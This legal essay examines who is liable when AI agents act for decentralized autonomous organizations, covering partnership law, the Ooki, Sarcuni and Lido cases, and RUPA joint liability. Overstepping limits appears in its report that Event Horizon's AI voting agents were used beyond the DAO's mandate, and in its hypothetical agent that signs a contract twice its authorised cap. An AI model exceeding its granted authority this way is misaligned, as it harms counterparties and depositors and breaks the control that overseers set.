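# Who bears liability when an AI agent acts for a decentralized organization

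## What a decentralized organization is and how an AI agent acts for it

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that holds funds and makes decisions through token votes on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. DAOs run lending markets, exchanges and grant programs, and many have never registered a company or any other legal entity. Some now let AI agents carry out their decisions. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and takes actions towards a goal, such as moving money into whichever loan pays best. When an agent loses an outsider's money, the outsider may find no registered company to sue and see only account numbers for the token holders. Someone may still be liable, and who that is depends mostly on partnership law, agency law, negligence and strict liability, which are all older than blockchains and AI.

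### How a DAO works

Membership starts with a governance token, a tradable digital asset that carries a vote. Buyers can usually get one on an exchange without signing anything or giving the DAO their name. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, likens most DAOs to public companies: token holders vote on proposals in proportion to what they own, as shareholders do, though a blockchain counts the votes instead of a person. Liability is an important difference, because token holders in an unregistered DAO may lack the protection from creditors that a company gives its shareholders.

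A DAO's treasury is the assets it controls in common. Much of a treasury typically sits in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out set instructions, such as a payment, once certain conditions are met. A successful vote can be one of those conditions. An ordinary example from 2026 comes from the DAO behind the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which issues readable names for blockchain addresses. Its token holders first approved an incentive program in a poll that moved no money. avsa.eth, in *[EP 6.48] [Executable] Delegation Incentives Program (Funding Transfer)*, then proposed the executable version, a transaction sending 90,000 ENS tokens and 5 ETH from the treasury to a multisig. A multisig is a wallet that moves funds only when a set number of named keys sign, for example three of five. Code carried out the transfer to the multisig, but people had to decide who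 got what, and the keyholders were to pay the money out over three monthly rounds.

Few token holders follow any of this closely. Many hand their votes to a delegate, who votes for them while they keep the tokens. Arbitrum, a DAO that governs a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, had around 240,000 delegates with the voting power of 320 million ARB tokens in March 2025, according to Dune's *Arbitrum DAO*. The blog essay *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* still puts turnout under 20% in most DAOs and says that less than 1% of holders often control 90% of the voting power. A DAO pays contributors from its treasury to do the daily work. They include programmers, risk analysts and sometimes whole companies. A claimant can find contributors far more easily than anonymous token holders.

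### Four roles for an AI agent

For liability, how much the DAO lets an AI agent decide matters more than how capable the agent is. At the low end, the agent carries out a single approved proposal. For example, token holders vote to exchange 100 ETH for dollars, and the agent chooses when and on which exchange to trade. Anyone can compare the result with the text of the proposal.

A standing mandate gives the AI agent much more discretion, because it manages funds or sets terms for months without a vote on each step. *$500K USDC Pilot Allocation Centrifuge × Giza AI Agents* (francxbt, 2025) describes an offer by Giza, which sells such software, to manage $500,000 for Centrifuge, a DAO that brings conventional assets onto a blockchain. Giza aimed at a yield of about 15% a year. Its AI agent would compare lending rates and move money only where the gain exceeded the cost. It would deal only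 with approved lending services, through keys that expired automatically and that Centrifuge could revoke at any time. This was a sales proposal, and a running deployment may look different. Giza offered to let Centrifuge run the AI agent itself or to run it on Centrifuge's behalf. That choice determines who the operator is, meaning whoever configures and runs an AI agent for the organization, and an operator is an obvious person to accuse of carelessness.

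Limits of this kind can be written into the code. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) models them as a function that takes an AI agent, a transaction and the current state of the blockchain, and returns "allow" or "deny". A spending cap or an expiry date is easy to express this way. But the function governs only transactions on the blockchain, so a smart contract can't stop an AI agent with an email account from accepting a written offer for twice its spending cap.

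An AI agent serving as a delegate votes but spends no money itself, though its vote may help to release money or appoint whoever spends it. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) cites the UOMI Network, where AI agents vote on behalf of token holders under rules stored in advance on the blockchain.

In the most autonomous case, the AI agent holds its own keys and sets policy, so no person can overrule it. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) outlines how this could work. Opening a bank account requires an identity document, but a blockchain account requires only a pair of cryptographic keys, which software can generate for itself. Xu proposes this as a future design and says current AI agents still depend on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys. Without such a human, a claimant may struggle to find a defendant.

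It is hard to say how many AI agents fill these roles. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), with market data from September 1, 2026, sorts 855 blockchain projects by function and puts 185 of them under autonomous trading and portfolio management. But *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), an empirical study of investment products of this type, finds that the vast majority of the "agents" do not trade autonomously. A claimant should therefore check early on whether an AI agent chose the harmful act, or whether a person chose it and the product was only labeled an AI agent.

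### Two deployments

The best-documented AI delegate operated in Arbitrum. In September 2024 the DAO voted to lend 7,000,000 ARB of voting power from its treasury for one year to a pool run by a team named Event Horizon. The loan was meant to let people with few tokens vote with the borrowed power. *Lessons Learned* reports only 10 to 15 voters per proposal, against a target of 2,625 participants. Event Horizon then turned to AI agents, and the count rose to between 80 and 90 votes per proposal.

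Event Horizon's *Technical specifications* describe its AI agents as language models with the same weights, documents and tools. The agents differ only in a text about the user's personality and past exchanges, which the system adds to the start of every prompt. Event Horizon explains that the agents vote on a copy of each proposal, and that the pool's entire vote then goes to the winning side. About 45 nearly identical agents could therefore direct seven million ARB.

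Nobody had asked the DAO about the change. In May 2025 L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* noted that AI voting "was not in the scope of the original proposal" and invited token holders to approve the new course, with less voting power or none. Event Horizon supported the proposal. The token holders cut the delegation to 100,000 ARB, and according to an update in the *[RFC] Proposal* thread the managers of the DAO's multisig began returning the other 6,900,000 to the treasury. The delegates objected to the lack of consent and did not allege that a bad vote had cost anyone money. If one had, a lawyer would have recognized the problem of someone using a mandate for a purpose it did not cover, leaving the organization to decide whether to adopt the result.

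Money did go missing at Aave, a large lending service controlled by a DAO. Users deposit crypto-assets, which others borrow against collateral. Aave had let software adjust its lending terms for some time. *Caps AGRS activation on Base/Avalanche* reports 55 automatic changes to the caps on deposits and loans on one network, all without trouble. In November 2025 the token holders approved a wider framework for such programs, called "Risk Agents". The proposal, *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents*, promised "full control under DAO ownership". Goverland's 2025 record of the *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents* vote shows about 687,000 AAVE tokens in favor and none against.

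On March 10, 2026, a newly installed Risk Agent sent its first update to Aave's smart contracts. Its job was to maintain a ceiling on the reported price of wstETH, a token that represents ETH earning interest, so that nobody could inflate the price and borrow against it. The ceiling depends on a reference ratio and the date of that ratio. According to LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026), the ratio was more than a year out of date and needed to rise by about 6.1%, but the smart contract limited increases to 3% in three days. The agent supplied a date only seven days old, so the ratio was too low for its date, and the resulting ceiling was about 2.85% below the market price. Aave's contracts then classed sound loans as short of collateral and sold roughly $26.6 million of the collateral.

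Users lost much less than that, since the sales also paid down their debts. TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) proposed to refund 34 accounts with about 513 ETH, roughly $1 million, from the DAO's treasury. Recoveries from traders and others who had profited reduced the net cost to about 317 ETH. Chaos Labs, which operated the program, wrote in its *Post-Mortem* that "we accept the responsibility that comes with it", but also that the treasury would cover whatever the recoveries did not. One forum commenter agreed that users should be refunded immediately but wanted the responsible contractor to repay the treasury, arguing that contractors would otherwise have no financial reason to test properly.

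Neither company describes the Risk Agent as running on an AI model, so Aave's case is only a parallel to that of an AI agent. LlamaRisk called the failure "deterministic and reproducible", the sort a simulation catches beforehand, but noted that outsiders could not inspect the code that produced the update. Xia and colleagues observe that engineers can formally verify a rule-based program against its specification, but that current methods do not allow this for a large language model. Proof is therefore harder with a language model, because what a careful operator should have tested is much more open to argument.

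### Kinds of claim and grounds of liability

Aave's token holders could settle the matter among themselves, but a user whom a DAO refuses to pay needs a legal claim. For a contract claim, the user must show that the defendant, or someone with power to bind the defendant, made an agreement that was then broken. Contract damages aim to put the claimant in the position that performance would have. Tort covers wrongs that don't depend on a promise, such as negligence and fraud, and its damages aim to restore the claimant's position before the wrong. A depositor may have both claims, one under the terms of the deposit and one for careless management. A public agency can seek a regulatory penalty for breach of a statute, often without having to show that anyone lost money. The fine goes to the state, and victims receive money from the case only if the agency also wins an order for repayment.

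A defendant can be liable in tort on several grounds. The simplest is the defendant's own fault, either an intentional wrong or a failure to take reasonable care. Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong. An employer, for example, is liable for wrongs an employee commits on the job, even if the employer took every care. Vicarious liability fits AI agents badly because software is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong for which someone else could be liable. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness or intent. In many legal systems it applies to makers of defective products and to people who carry on unusually dangerous activities.

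Partnership law can also make members liable regardless of their own conduct. A general partnership exists when two or more persons carry on a business for profit as co-owners, whether or not they meant to form one, and its partners are liable for its debts. American courts have let partnership claims against DAOs and their backers proceed, though AI agents were not the central issue in those cases.

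### The lending DAO

A hypothetical DAO lends outsiders' deposits for profit. It has registered no legal entity and falls under California law. It has 2,000 token holders and a treasury of $6 million. The holders pass a proposal to let an AI agent set the lending limits and sign deals worth up to $500,000. Only 200 of them vote, and together they hold 40% of the tokens. A company that contributes to the DAO configures the agent, which runs on a commercial AI model. Any three of the five signers of a multisig can switch the agent off.

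The AI agent sets reckless limits, and outside depositors lose $10 million. It also signs a service contract for $1 million, twice what the vote allowed. Seven parties or groups have reason to worry about liability.

| Party | Share of tokens | Part in the events |
|---|---|---|
| Venture fund | 12% | Voted yes and promoted the DAO |
| Small holder | 0.01% | Voted yes |
| Opponent | 2% | Voted no |
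| Absent holder | 3% | Never voted |
| Contributor company | Not specified | Configured the AI agent, as its operator |
| Five multisig signers | Not specified | Had the power, three together, to switch the AI agent off |
| Developer | Not specified | Made the underlying AI model |

The AI agent here works under a standing mandate, as the Risk Agents at Aave did. Aave's treasury could absorb the refund, but emptying the lending DAO's treasury would still leave the depositors $4 million short. The total shortfall would be $5 million if the other party to the service contract also recovered its full price. Whether the depositors can pursue the venture fund or the absent holder for the rest depends on whether the law treats the lending DAO as separate from its 2,000 token holders.

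## Can the organization be sued, and who are its partners

The lending DAO never registered, but an American court can still treat it as a legal body, either a general partnership or an unincorporated association, which is a group with a common purpose that has not registered as a company or similar entity. In either case, a claimant can sue the DAO and try to collect from its treasury. If the DAO is a partnership, the claimant can also pursue the partners' own assets. To recover the $4 million of their losses that the treasury cannot cover, the depositors must show that some token holders are partners or that someone else was at fault.

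### The two tests

Under section 16202(a) of California's Corporations Code, an organization's members are partners if they carry on a business for profit as co-owners. Whether they do is a question of fact, and courts look above all at whether the supposed partners had a right to take part in running the business. Contributions of money, property or work also point towards partnership, as do shared profits. But a California appeals court held in *Holmes v. Lerner* (1999) that profit sharing is only evidence of a partnership, because the legislature had removed it from the definition. Section 16202(b) excludes associations formed under another statute, so a DAO that registers as a company falls outside the test.

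An unincorporated association is easier to prove than a partnership. California's statutory definition, as quoted in the National Law Review, requires two or more persons "joined by mutual consent" for a common lawful purpose, with or without a profit motive. Federal courts use a similar test and look for a voluntary group, without a charter, that promotes a common objective. In *Karl Rove & Co. v. Thornburgh* (1994), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that partnership law governs members' liability for the association's debts if it operates for profit, and agency law if it does not. Members of a DAO that runs a business therefore face largely the same liability whether it is treated as an association or a partnership.

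### Voting as a form of membership

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives markets, applied these ideas to a DAO in September 2022. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner had run a margin-trading and lending service named bZx through their company, bZeroX LLC. Only they held the administrator keys, which let them suspend trading, rewrite the smart contracts and decide what happened to users' funds. In August 2021 they passed the keys to a DAO, whose token holders could propose and vote on changes. Kistner said on a public call that the founders could do nothing if regulators asked them to comply, because "we've given it all to the community". The DAO renamed itself Ooki DAO that December and continued to run the service in the same way.

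In the settlement order *In the Matter of bZeroX, LLC; Tom Bean; and Kyle Kistner*, the CFTC found that the service sold leveraged trades that only registered exchanges may offer. It classed Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association. Since the DAO had never defined its membership, the CFTC counted the token holders who had voted as members, reasoning that a person who votes has voluntarily joined the common project of governing the service. The CFTC treated the DAO as a profit-making association because it charged fees, liquidated users' collateral and had distributed revenue to members. Members of such an association are liable for its debts, as partners would be.

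Bean, Kistner and their company agreed to pay $250,000 and to stop taking part in Ooki DAO. They settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no judge had to decide whether voting makes a token holder a member.

Mersinger (2022), one of the agency's five commissioners, objected the same day in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger*. She agreed that a DAO must obey the law but found no basis in the Commodity Exchange Act for punishing people merely because they were members. The Act has its own rules on liability for another's violation, which cover principals whose agents break the law, people who control a violator, and people who knowingly help one. The CFTC had relied instead on three private disputes under state law, two about contracts and one about a broken leg. Mersinger would have charged Bean and Kistner with aiding and abetting, which requires knowledge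 and intentional help, and thought the evidence against them "compelling".

She also criticized making liability depend on voting. If two people hold the same tokens and the DAO holds a single vote, on a matter unrelated to any violation, only the one who votes becomes liable for everything the DAO does wrong. Holders who want to vote for compliance with the law would then be better off abstaining.

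Mersinger's complaint about legal authority is serious against a regulator, but it hardly helps the lending DAO's token holders. She objected that the CFTC had borrowed a theory "developed for contract and tort disputes between private parties", and the depositors' dispute is of that kind. Her criticism of using votes to decide who is a member does apply to the lending DAO. The opponent, who holds 2% of the tokens and voted against the AI agent, would be a member, while the absent holder, with 3%, would not.

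### Suing a DAO that does not answer

The CFTC sued Ooki DAO itself on the day of the settlement. The DAO had no office or representative to receive the court papers, so the CFTC submitted them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in the DAO's online forum. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2022) approved this on October 3.

Four outside parties, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, asked Judge William Orrick to reconsider. According to Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022), he then required the CFTC to serve two token holders as well, because it turned out that the agency knew who they were. He relied on a California statute that lets a judge order delivery to one or more members of an association that has no agent to accept service. The Block's *CFTC and crypto lawyers duke it out over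 service in Ooki* (2022) reports that lawyers for the outside parties argued at the hearing that the CFTC's method covered anyone who had ever used the platform. Orrick replied that the agency seemed to be suing "an entity, not a technology".

Judge Orrick confirmed that view on December 20 in the *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved*. He found that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association under California law and had received "both actual notice and the best notice practicable under the circumstances", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Court Rules Digital Asset DAOs Can Be Sued by the CFTC* (2023). The CFTC did not have to serve every token holder. Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022) adds that he regarded suing the organization and not the holders as a permissible litigation strategy.

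California's definition of an association requires a *lawful* common purpose. The CFTC was alleging an illegal business, but Orrick still found the definition satisfied. A claimant who accuses a DAO of breaking the law can therefore also call it an association, at least where running the business is not unlawful in itself.

Nobody appeared for Ooki DAO, and on June 8, 2023 Judge Orrick entered a default judgment against it. In the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), he accepted the CFTC's properly pleaded allegations as true, as courts do in a default, but declined to adopt the agency's proposed detailed findings of fact. He held that an association is a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act and can violate it. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. He also prohibited further violations and ordered the DAO's website shut down, saying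 this might be the only way to make the prohibition effective.

In *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley*, McGinley (2023) called the decision precedent-setting and "a wake-up call" to anyone who hoped to avoid the law by forming a DAO. It is a mixed precedent. The outside parties argued the legal question of what a DAO is, so Orrick heard both sides on that, but no defendant contested the facts. Orrick wrote that the founders had "admitted" unlawful operation in their settlement, although they had settled without admitting anything. He also entered judgment against Ooki DAO alone and ordered no token holder to pay.

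The case is somewhat encouraging for the lending DAO's depositors. They could serve the DAO through its website and forum, and win a judgment against it even if none of its 2,000 holders responded.

### Every token holder, or only those who take part

Private claimants argued that the same DAO was a partnership. In November 2021 an attacker emailed a bZx developer a Word document containing hidden malware, used it to obtain a private key, and took about $55 million of users' assets. The key worked on two of the three blockchains that bZx used, because the developers had finished securing only the third. The DAO voted for a compensation plan built partly on "debt tokens", which it would buy back gradually. The victims estimated that full repayment would take thousands of years. Nineteen of them, who had lost a total of $1.7 million, sued for negligence and named the founders, two of their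 companies and two investment firms as partners.

In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California to dismiss the case. They hardly disputed that bZx was an association of several persons or that it ran a business for profit, so the argument was about co-ownership. They argued that a BZRX token gave its owner only a fraction of the governance rights, over a narrow range of settings. Judge Larry Burns answered that partners need not each control the whole enterprise. Holders could vote to hire people from the treasury, change the DAO's policies or pay the treasury out to themselves. Burns also treated the power to pay out the treasury as evidence of shared profits, although the defendants called any such payout speculative. He added that if people agree to share profits, a court can infer that they agreed to share losses.

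The defendants warned of a "radical expansion" of partnership law that would expose every token holder to unlimited liability. Burns was not persuaded, because the DAO's founders had chosen not to register it in a form with limited liability. He quoted Kistner's call about giving everything to the community as evidence of their reasons.

Burns therefore concluded that "anyone holding a BZRX token is a partner". The plaintiffs had only to allege that a defendant held tokens, or took part in decisions in a way that implied holding them. Burns dismissed the partnership claim against Leveragebox LLC, which operated the bZx trading platform at the time of the theft, because the plaintiffs had not alleged that it held tokens, helped to manage the DAO or shared in the profits. The two investment firms denied that they had ever owned BZRX, but he kept them in the case and let either side ask for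 limited disclosure of evidence on the point.

Another limit is that a court's power over a partnership does not automatically extend to each partner. Burns found it plausible that Bean was a partner but dismissed the claim against him because the plaintiffs had linked him to California only through his communications with Kistner, who had moved there. If a DAO has token holders around the world, this limit could protect more of them than any argument about partnership law.

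A test that treats every token holder as a partner can also make partners of the victims. The defendants pointed out that users who owned BZRX would be partners too, and equally liable for the DAO's negligence. The complaint stated only that no plaintiff had "meaningful stakes" in the token. Burns accepted that this might mean they held none, and left the question for later.

Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* cautions against hasty conclusions from *Sarcuni*, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must accept the plaintiffs' alleged facts as true. Burns held only that token holders would be partners if those facts were right. Orrick's September 2023 ruling in *Houghton v. Leshner* was also provisional. Buyers of the token of Compound, another lending DAO, had sued its founder and several investors. Orrick refused to dismiss the claims and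 left the exact extent of each defendant's liability until after the parties had produced their evidence.

The most detailed opinion on who counts as a partner concerns Lido DAO. Its business is staking, which means it pools users' ETH, deposits it to help run the Ethereum blockchain, and shares the rewards. Lido kept 5% of the rewards on deposits that the complaint valued at more than $30 billion. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's LDO tokens on an exchange in the spring of 2023 and sold them at a loss in June. He sued, claiming that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities. Two founders lived far from the United States and the third's whereabouts were unknown, so he also sued four investment firms as Lido's partners.

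In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Samuels argued that Lido's partners were those able to take a meaningful part in its business, which in practice meant large holders. The bZx victims had argued that every holder was a partner. Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California found Samuels's theory plausible and applied it to each investor.

- Paradigm had bought 10% of all LDO. An outside firm had written that it guided Lido's development, and Lido's own website praised the expertise it could bring to governance.
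- Andreessen Horowitz had paid $70 million, announced that it would be a "governance participant" and on one occasion expressed a view on what Lido should focus on.
- Dragonfly was a closer call. It had bought $25 million of tokens, voted to sell itself more, and said that it looked forward to being more active in governance.
- Robot Ventures had praised Lido and bought an unknown share of a batch of 30 million LDO. Samuels had not alleged that it took part in governance or said that it would, and Chhabria dismissed the claim against it.

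The investors also objected that California law requires all existing partners to consent to a new one, and requires a partnership to buy out a partner who leaves. Neither rule seems to fit a token that anyone can trade. Chhabria replied that partners can change these default rules by agreement, even an unspoken one. He could infer that the founders had agreed to replace them, because they had built a DAO that people join by buying tokens and leave by selling them. He also rejected the claim that each partner must have ultimate control of the business. The partnership as a whole must have that control, but each partner needs only a right to share in management.

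Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, warned that even a forum post could now make someone liable. DL News also quotes a commentator who thought such reactions "overblown" at this early stage of a lawsuit. Chhabria's opinion supports the commentator, because he relied on the combination of Andreessen Horowitz's stated views on governance, the $70 million it had spent and its promise to participate.

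*Samuels* does not reject *Sarcuni*, though, because Chhabria ruled on the theory Samuels had chosen. He wrote that the evidence might later show that the partners were the founders alone or everyone who held any LDO. The wording of California's test arguably favors the wider view, because the test depends on a right to share in management and nearly every governance token carries a vote. But Samuels alleged that people who kept LDO with certain exchanges could not vote it, and such holders have a good argument that they are not partners on either view.

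### The argument that a DAO is only software

Lido did not respond to the lawsuit. A company named Dolphin CL appeared instead, "with respect to" Lido, and argued that there was no one to sue. It said that Lido was a set of programs on a public blockchain, that anybody could copy the open-source code and run another version, and that Lido DAO was just another smart contract system.

Chhabria rejected the argument. Samuels had described an organization that made decisions by vote, kept its share of the rewards in a treasury and had hired more than 70 people. Dolphin called the votes "polls" and said that Lido could not have employees because it was not a legal entity, which Chhabria found circular. It also did not matter that the code was freely available, because Samuels was suing whoever operated one particular deployment of it. The investors had not made the argument, and Chhabria remarked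 that they lacked "the audacity". Orrick had already rejected a version of it. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Collective Ooki DAO an Entity That Can Be Sued, Judge Says* (2022) reports that he saw Ooki DAO as a group of people with a common purpose and more than a technological tool.

AI agents could make the argument harder to dismiss by weakening the facts that Chhabria relied on. They would first replace the employees, by doing the marketing, programming and risk management. They might then replace human voters, if most token holders delegated their votes to AI agents, as some users of Arbitrum's Event Horizon pool did. A defendant could then say, almost accurately, that the remaining organization was a treasury and some software.

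Even so, someone would have owned the treasury and decided to put the software in charge of it. In the lending DAO, 200 holders voted on whether the AI agent should set the lending limits, and three signers could have switched it off at any time. Chhabria's point about deployments also applies. Many other businesses may use the same commercial AI model, but the depositors would be suing the group that put it in charge of their money. *Samuels* did not involve an AI agent, so this slightly extends its reasoning.

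The defendants' best precedents concern code that no person controls. Eight days after the Lido ruling, the Fifth Circuit decided *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a case about Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' crypto-assets to hide where they came from. The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash under a statute that allowed it to block the property of foreign persons. The court held that the smart contracts in dispute were not property, because nobody could own them, change them or stop others from using them, and that the Treasury had therefore exceeded its powers.

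*Van Loon* concerned a sanctions statute and code that its creators had made permanently unalterable. The Fifth Circuit did not hold that the people behind a DAO are immune from suit. The decision also does not help a DAO that can alter its code or, like the lending DAO, switch off the AI agent running on that code.

In *Risley v. Universal Navigation* (2023), buyers of fraudulent tokens sued the developers and investors of Uniswap, an automated exchange on which anyone can list a token, because they could not identify the tokens' issuers. A federal court in New York dismissed the case, comparing it to a suit against the New York Stock Exchange over an issuer's fraud. Chhabria distinguished *Risley* because Samuels had bought Lido's own token and was suing the organization that issued it. The lending DAO's depositors are in a similar position to Samuels on this point. They lost money because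 of limits set by the DAO's own AI agent, acting on its mandate, rather than through an outsider's fraud on a neutral platform.

### English law

An English court would ask much the same question about partnership. The Partnership Act 1890 defines a partnership as the relation between persons who carry on a business in common with a view of profit, and they do not have to register or intend to be called partners. The unincorporated association is a narrower category in England than in California. English courts define it as a group with common purposes other than business, so a DAO that lends for profit would not fit. An English association also has no legal personality, so a claimant generally has to sue its members or its committee.

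In a July 2024 scoping paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, found that the term "DAO" covers too many arrangements for a single legal answer. A DAO with no registered entity might be a general partnership or an unincorporated association, depending on what its participants do and have agreed. The Commission did not recommend a special legal form for DAOs for now. An unregistered lending DAO in London would therefore run the same risk of being treated as a partnership as one in San Francisco, with less case law on which of its holders are partners.

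### Classifying the lending DAO

Under California law the lending DAO is almost certainly an unincorporated association, because its 2,000 holders joined voluntarily by buying tokens and lending is a lawful purpose. It is very probably also a general partnership, because it lends other people's deposits for profit and its token holders control the treasury and choose who or what runs the business. Their vote to give the AI agent its powers was itself an act of management. Partners can leave the daily work to one partner or an outside manager and remain partners, and nothing in section 16202 suggests that a software manager would change this.

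Who the partners are is much less certain. The table applies the three approaches to the parties in the case.

| Party | Every token holder (*Sarcuni*) | Holders who voted (CFTC) | Holders able to take a meaningful part (*Samuels*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture fund, 12% | Partner | Partner | Very probably a partner |
| Small holder, 0.01% | Partner | Partner | Probably not |
| Opponent, 2% | Partner | Partner | Uncertain |
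| Absent holder, 3% | Partner | Not a partner | Probably not |
| Contributor company | Only if it holds tokens | Only if it voted tokens | Only if it takes part in governance |
| Multisig signers | Only if they hold tokens | Only if they voted tokens | Only if they take part in governance |
| Developer | Not a partner | Not a partner | Not a partner |

The venture fund is at serious risk of being treated as a partner under every approach. It holds a larger share than Paradigm bought in Lido, and it voted its tokens and promoted the DAO. Low turnout adds to the risk. Holders voted only 40% of the tokens, so the fund's 12% of all tokens amounted to 30% of the votes cast.

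By the same arithmetic, the opponent had 5% of the votes cast, enough to matter in a close contest. Voting "no" is a weak defense to partnership because, as Chhabria noted, partners do not have to agree on everything. The absent holder owns more tokens than the opponent but resembles Robot Ventures, which had bought tokens and, as far as Samuels alleged, done nothing else. A depositor who wants to count the absent holder as a partner would have to argue for the *Sarcuni* approach, under which merely having the right to vote is enough.

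The contributor company does not become a partner by running the AI agent, just as Leveragebox did not become one by running the bZx platform. The signers' power to switch the agent off is some evidence that they control the business, but without tokens or a share of the profits, they look more like its officers than its owners. Depositors would have to sue the signers, the company and the developer for their own carelessness.

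Before choosing a legal theory, the depositors should also check whether they hold any of the DAO's tokens. Under the *Sarcuni* approach, they can name any of the 2,000 holders as a partner, but a depositor who kept even a few tokens would be a partner too.

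## How much a token holder can be made to pay

A depositor who shows that the venture fund is a partner can seek much more than 12% of the loss from the fund. The rules come from the Revised Uniform Partnership Act (RUPA), a model statute of the 1990s. About 80% of US states and territories, including California, have enacted a version of it, according to Harris Sliwoski's *The DAO of Joint Liability* (2025). RUPA's drafters acknowledge in their comments, which the Maine Legislature printed with its own version, that they had small and often informal firms in mind. They expected larger firms to have a partnership agreement. The lending DAO and its 2,000 token holders have no written agreement, so the default rules apply unless a court infers an unspoken one.

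### The whole shortfall from any one partner

All partners are "liable jointly and severally for all obligations of the partnership" under section 16306(a) of California's Corporations Code, as printed in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024). A creditor can therefore collect the entire debt from one partner, who must then recover the others' shares from them. If every token holder is a partner, then once the $6 million treasury is gone, the depositors can seek the remaining $4 million from any one of them, even the holder with 0.01% of the tokens.

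Harris Sliwoski traces this rule to the *compagnia* of thirteenth-century Italy, a family firm whose members were liable for one another's deals. Later firms admitted outsiders, but only with the existing members' permission. A token holder cannot control who else buys tokens, which is why the investors in the Lido case objected to being liable for strangers.

The rule does not apply if the claimant has agreed otherwise. A DAO could therefore limit depositors' claims to the treasury as a term of every deposit. A court would still have to decide whether depositors had accepted a term on a web page they may never have opened.

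### The treasury first

Under section 16307, as printed in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), a judgment against a partnership is not a judgment against its partners. The depositors must therefore name and serve each holder whose assets they want, and win a judgment against that holder too. The default judgment against Ooki DAO named no holder, so it would not have met this requirement. The depositors can still sue the DAO and the fund together. Cal Corporate Law's *No Separate Action For Partners* describes a case in which two partners argued that a creditor first had to win against the partnership and find its assets insufficient. Judge Edward Chen disagreed and kept them in the lawsuit.

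Even with a judgment against the fund, the depositors must normally exhaust the treasury before they touch the fund's own money. RUPA's drafters wrote that this makes partners "more in the nature of guarantors than principal debtors". Section 16307(d) lets a creditor go after a partner's assets in five situations:

- The creditor has tried to collect a judgment from the partnership and has come up short.
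- The partnership is bankrupt.
- The partner has agreed that the creditor need not exhaust the partnership's assets.
- A court gives permission, for example because the partnership's assets are clearly insufficient.
- The partner is liable for some reason other than being a partner, such as having personally committed the wrong.

A court could grant permission quickly for a DAO, because anyone can read the treasury's balance on the blockchain and see that $6 million won't cover the $10 million owed. With permission, the depositors could in principle collect the full $10 million from the fund, leaving the fund to recover $6 million from the treasury. But the judge has discretion and might well let them take only the $4 million shortfall.

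### Holders who come and go

Under section 16306(b), new partners are not personally liable for debts the partnership incurred before they joined, so they can lose only what they invested to those debts. This largely addresses the concern, raised in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* on Eric Goldman's blog, that someone who buys tokens on the market could take on an organization's "legacy liabilities" without limit. However, the buyer is exposed to new debts immediately.

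If token holders are treated as partners, those who sell remain liable for debts incurred while they were partners, but generally not for later ones, under Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 16703*.

The date a debt arose therefore matters. RUPA's drafters explain that a contract debt generally arises when the parties make the contract, and a tort debt when the wrongful conduct occurs, even if the harm comes later. They wanted to stop firms from misbehaving and then registering for limited liability before the damage appeared. The lending DAO's service contract has a clear date, but any debt for the depositors' losses is harder to date because the conduct behind them stretches from the vote, through the contributor company's configuration of the AI agent, to each limit the agent set and each day the signers left it running.

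Suppose a holder sold a week after the vote and a week before the first reckless limit. The depositors can claim the whole $4 million from this person if the wrong was the vote, but nothing if it was the limit. If the AI agent set thirty reckless limits in a month, there could be thirty different groups of partners, each liable for a different part of the loss.

Governance tokens trade by the minute, so a court may have to work out who was a partner when the AI agent acted. That question rarely arises in an ordinary firm, where the partners might change once or twice a year. A blockchain records transfers in order, so a court could list the addresses that held tokens when the agent set a particular limit. But an exchange often keeps its customers' tokens in its own accounts, and trades between those customers are not recorded on the blockchain. *Governance Risks in Decentralized Autonomous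 Organizations (DAOs)* (2026) adds that people can borrow voting power briefly "without meaningful economic commitment". Someone who borrowed tokens, voted and returned them within minutes might have been a partner only for those minutes. The lender, who had money at stake before and after, might not have been a partner at the time of the vote.

Former partners can also be liable for some new transactions during the two years after they leave, but only if the other party reasonably believed they were still partners and had no notice of their departure. An anonymous holder faces little risk, since no depositor believed they were a partner. The venture fund is more exposed because it promoted the DAO. If it sold its tokens quietly and a depositor put money in a year later, trusting in its continued backing, the fund could still be liable. To reduce this risk, it could announce the sale or file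 a statement of dissociation, which under RUPA counts as notice to everyone after 90 days.

Under section 308 of RUPA, people who were never partners can be liable if they consented to being publicly presented as partners and a claimant relied on that when dealing with the firm. Crypto projects use the word "partner" loosely. According to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lido had called Robot Ventures, a venture fund, a key "strategic partner". A depositor who sued the fund on this basis would need to show that it had agreed to be described as a partner in the legal sense, and a favorable press release about its investment would fall well short of that.

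### Dividing the loss among the partners

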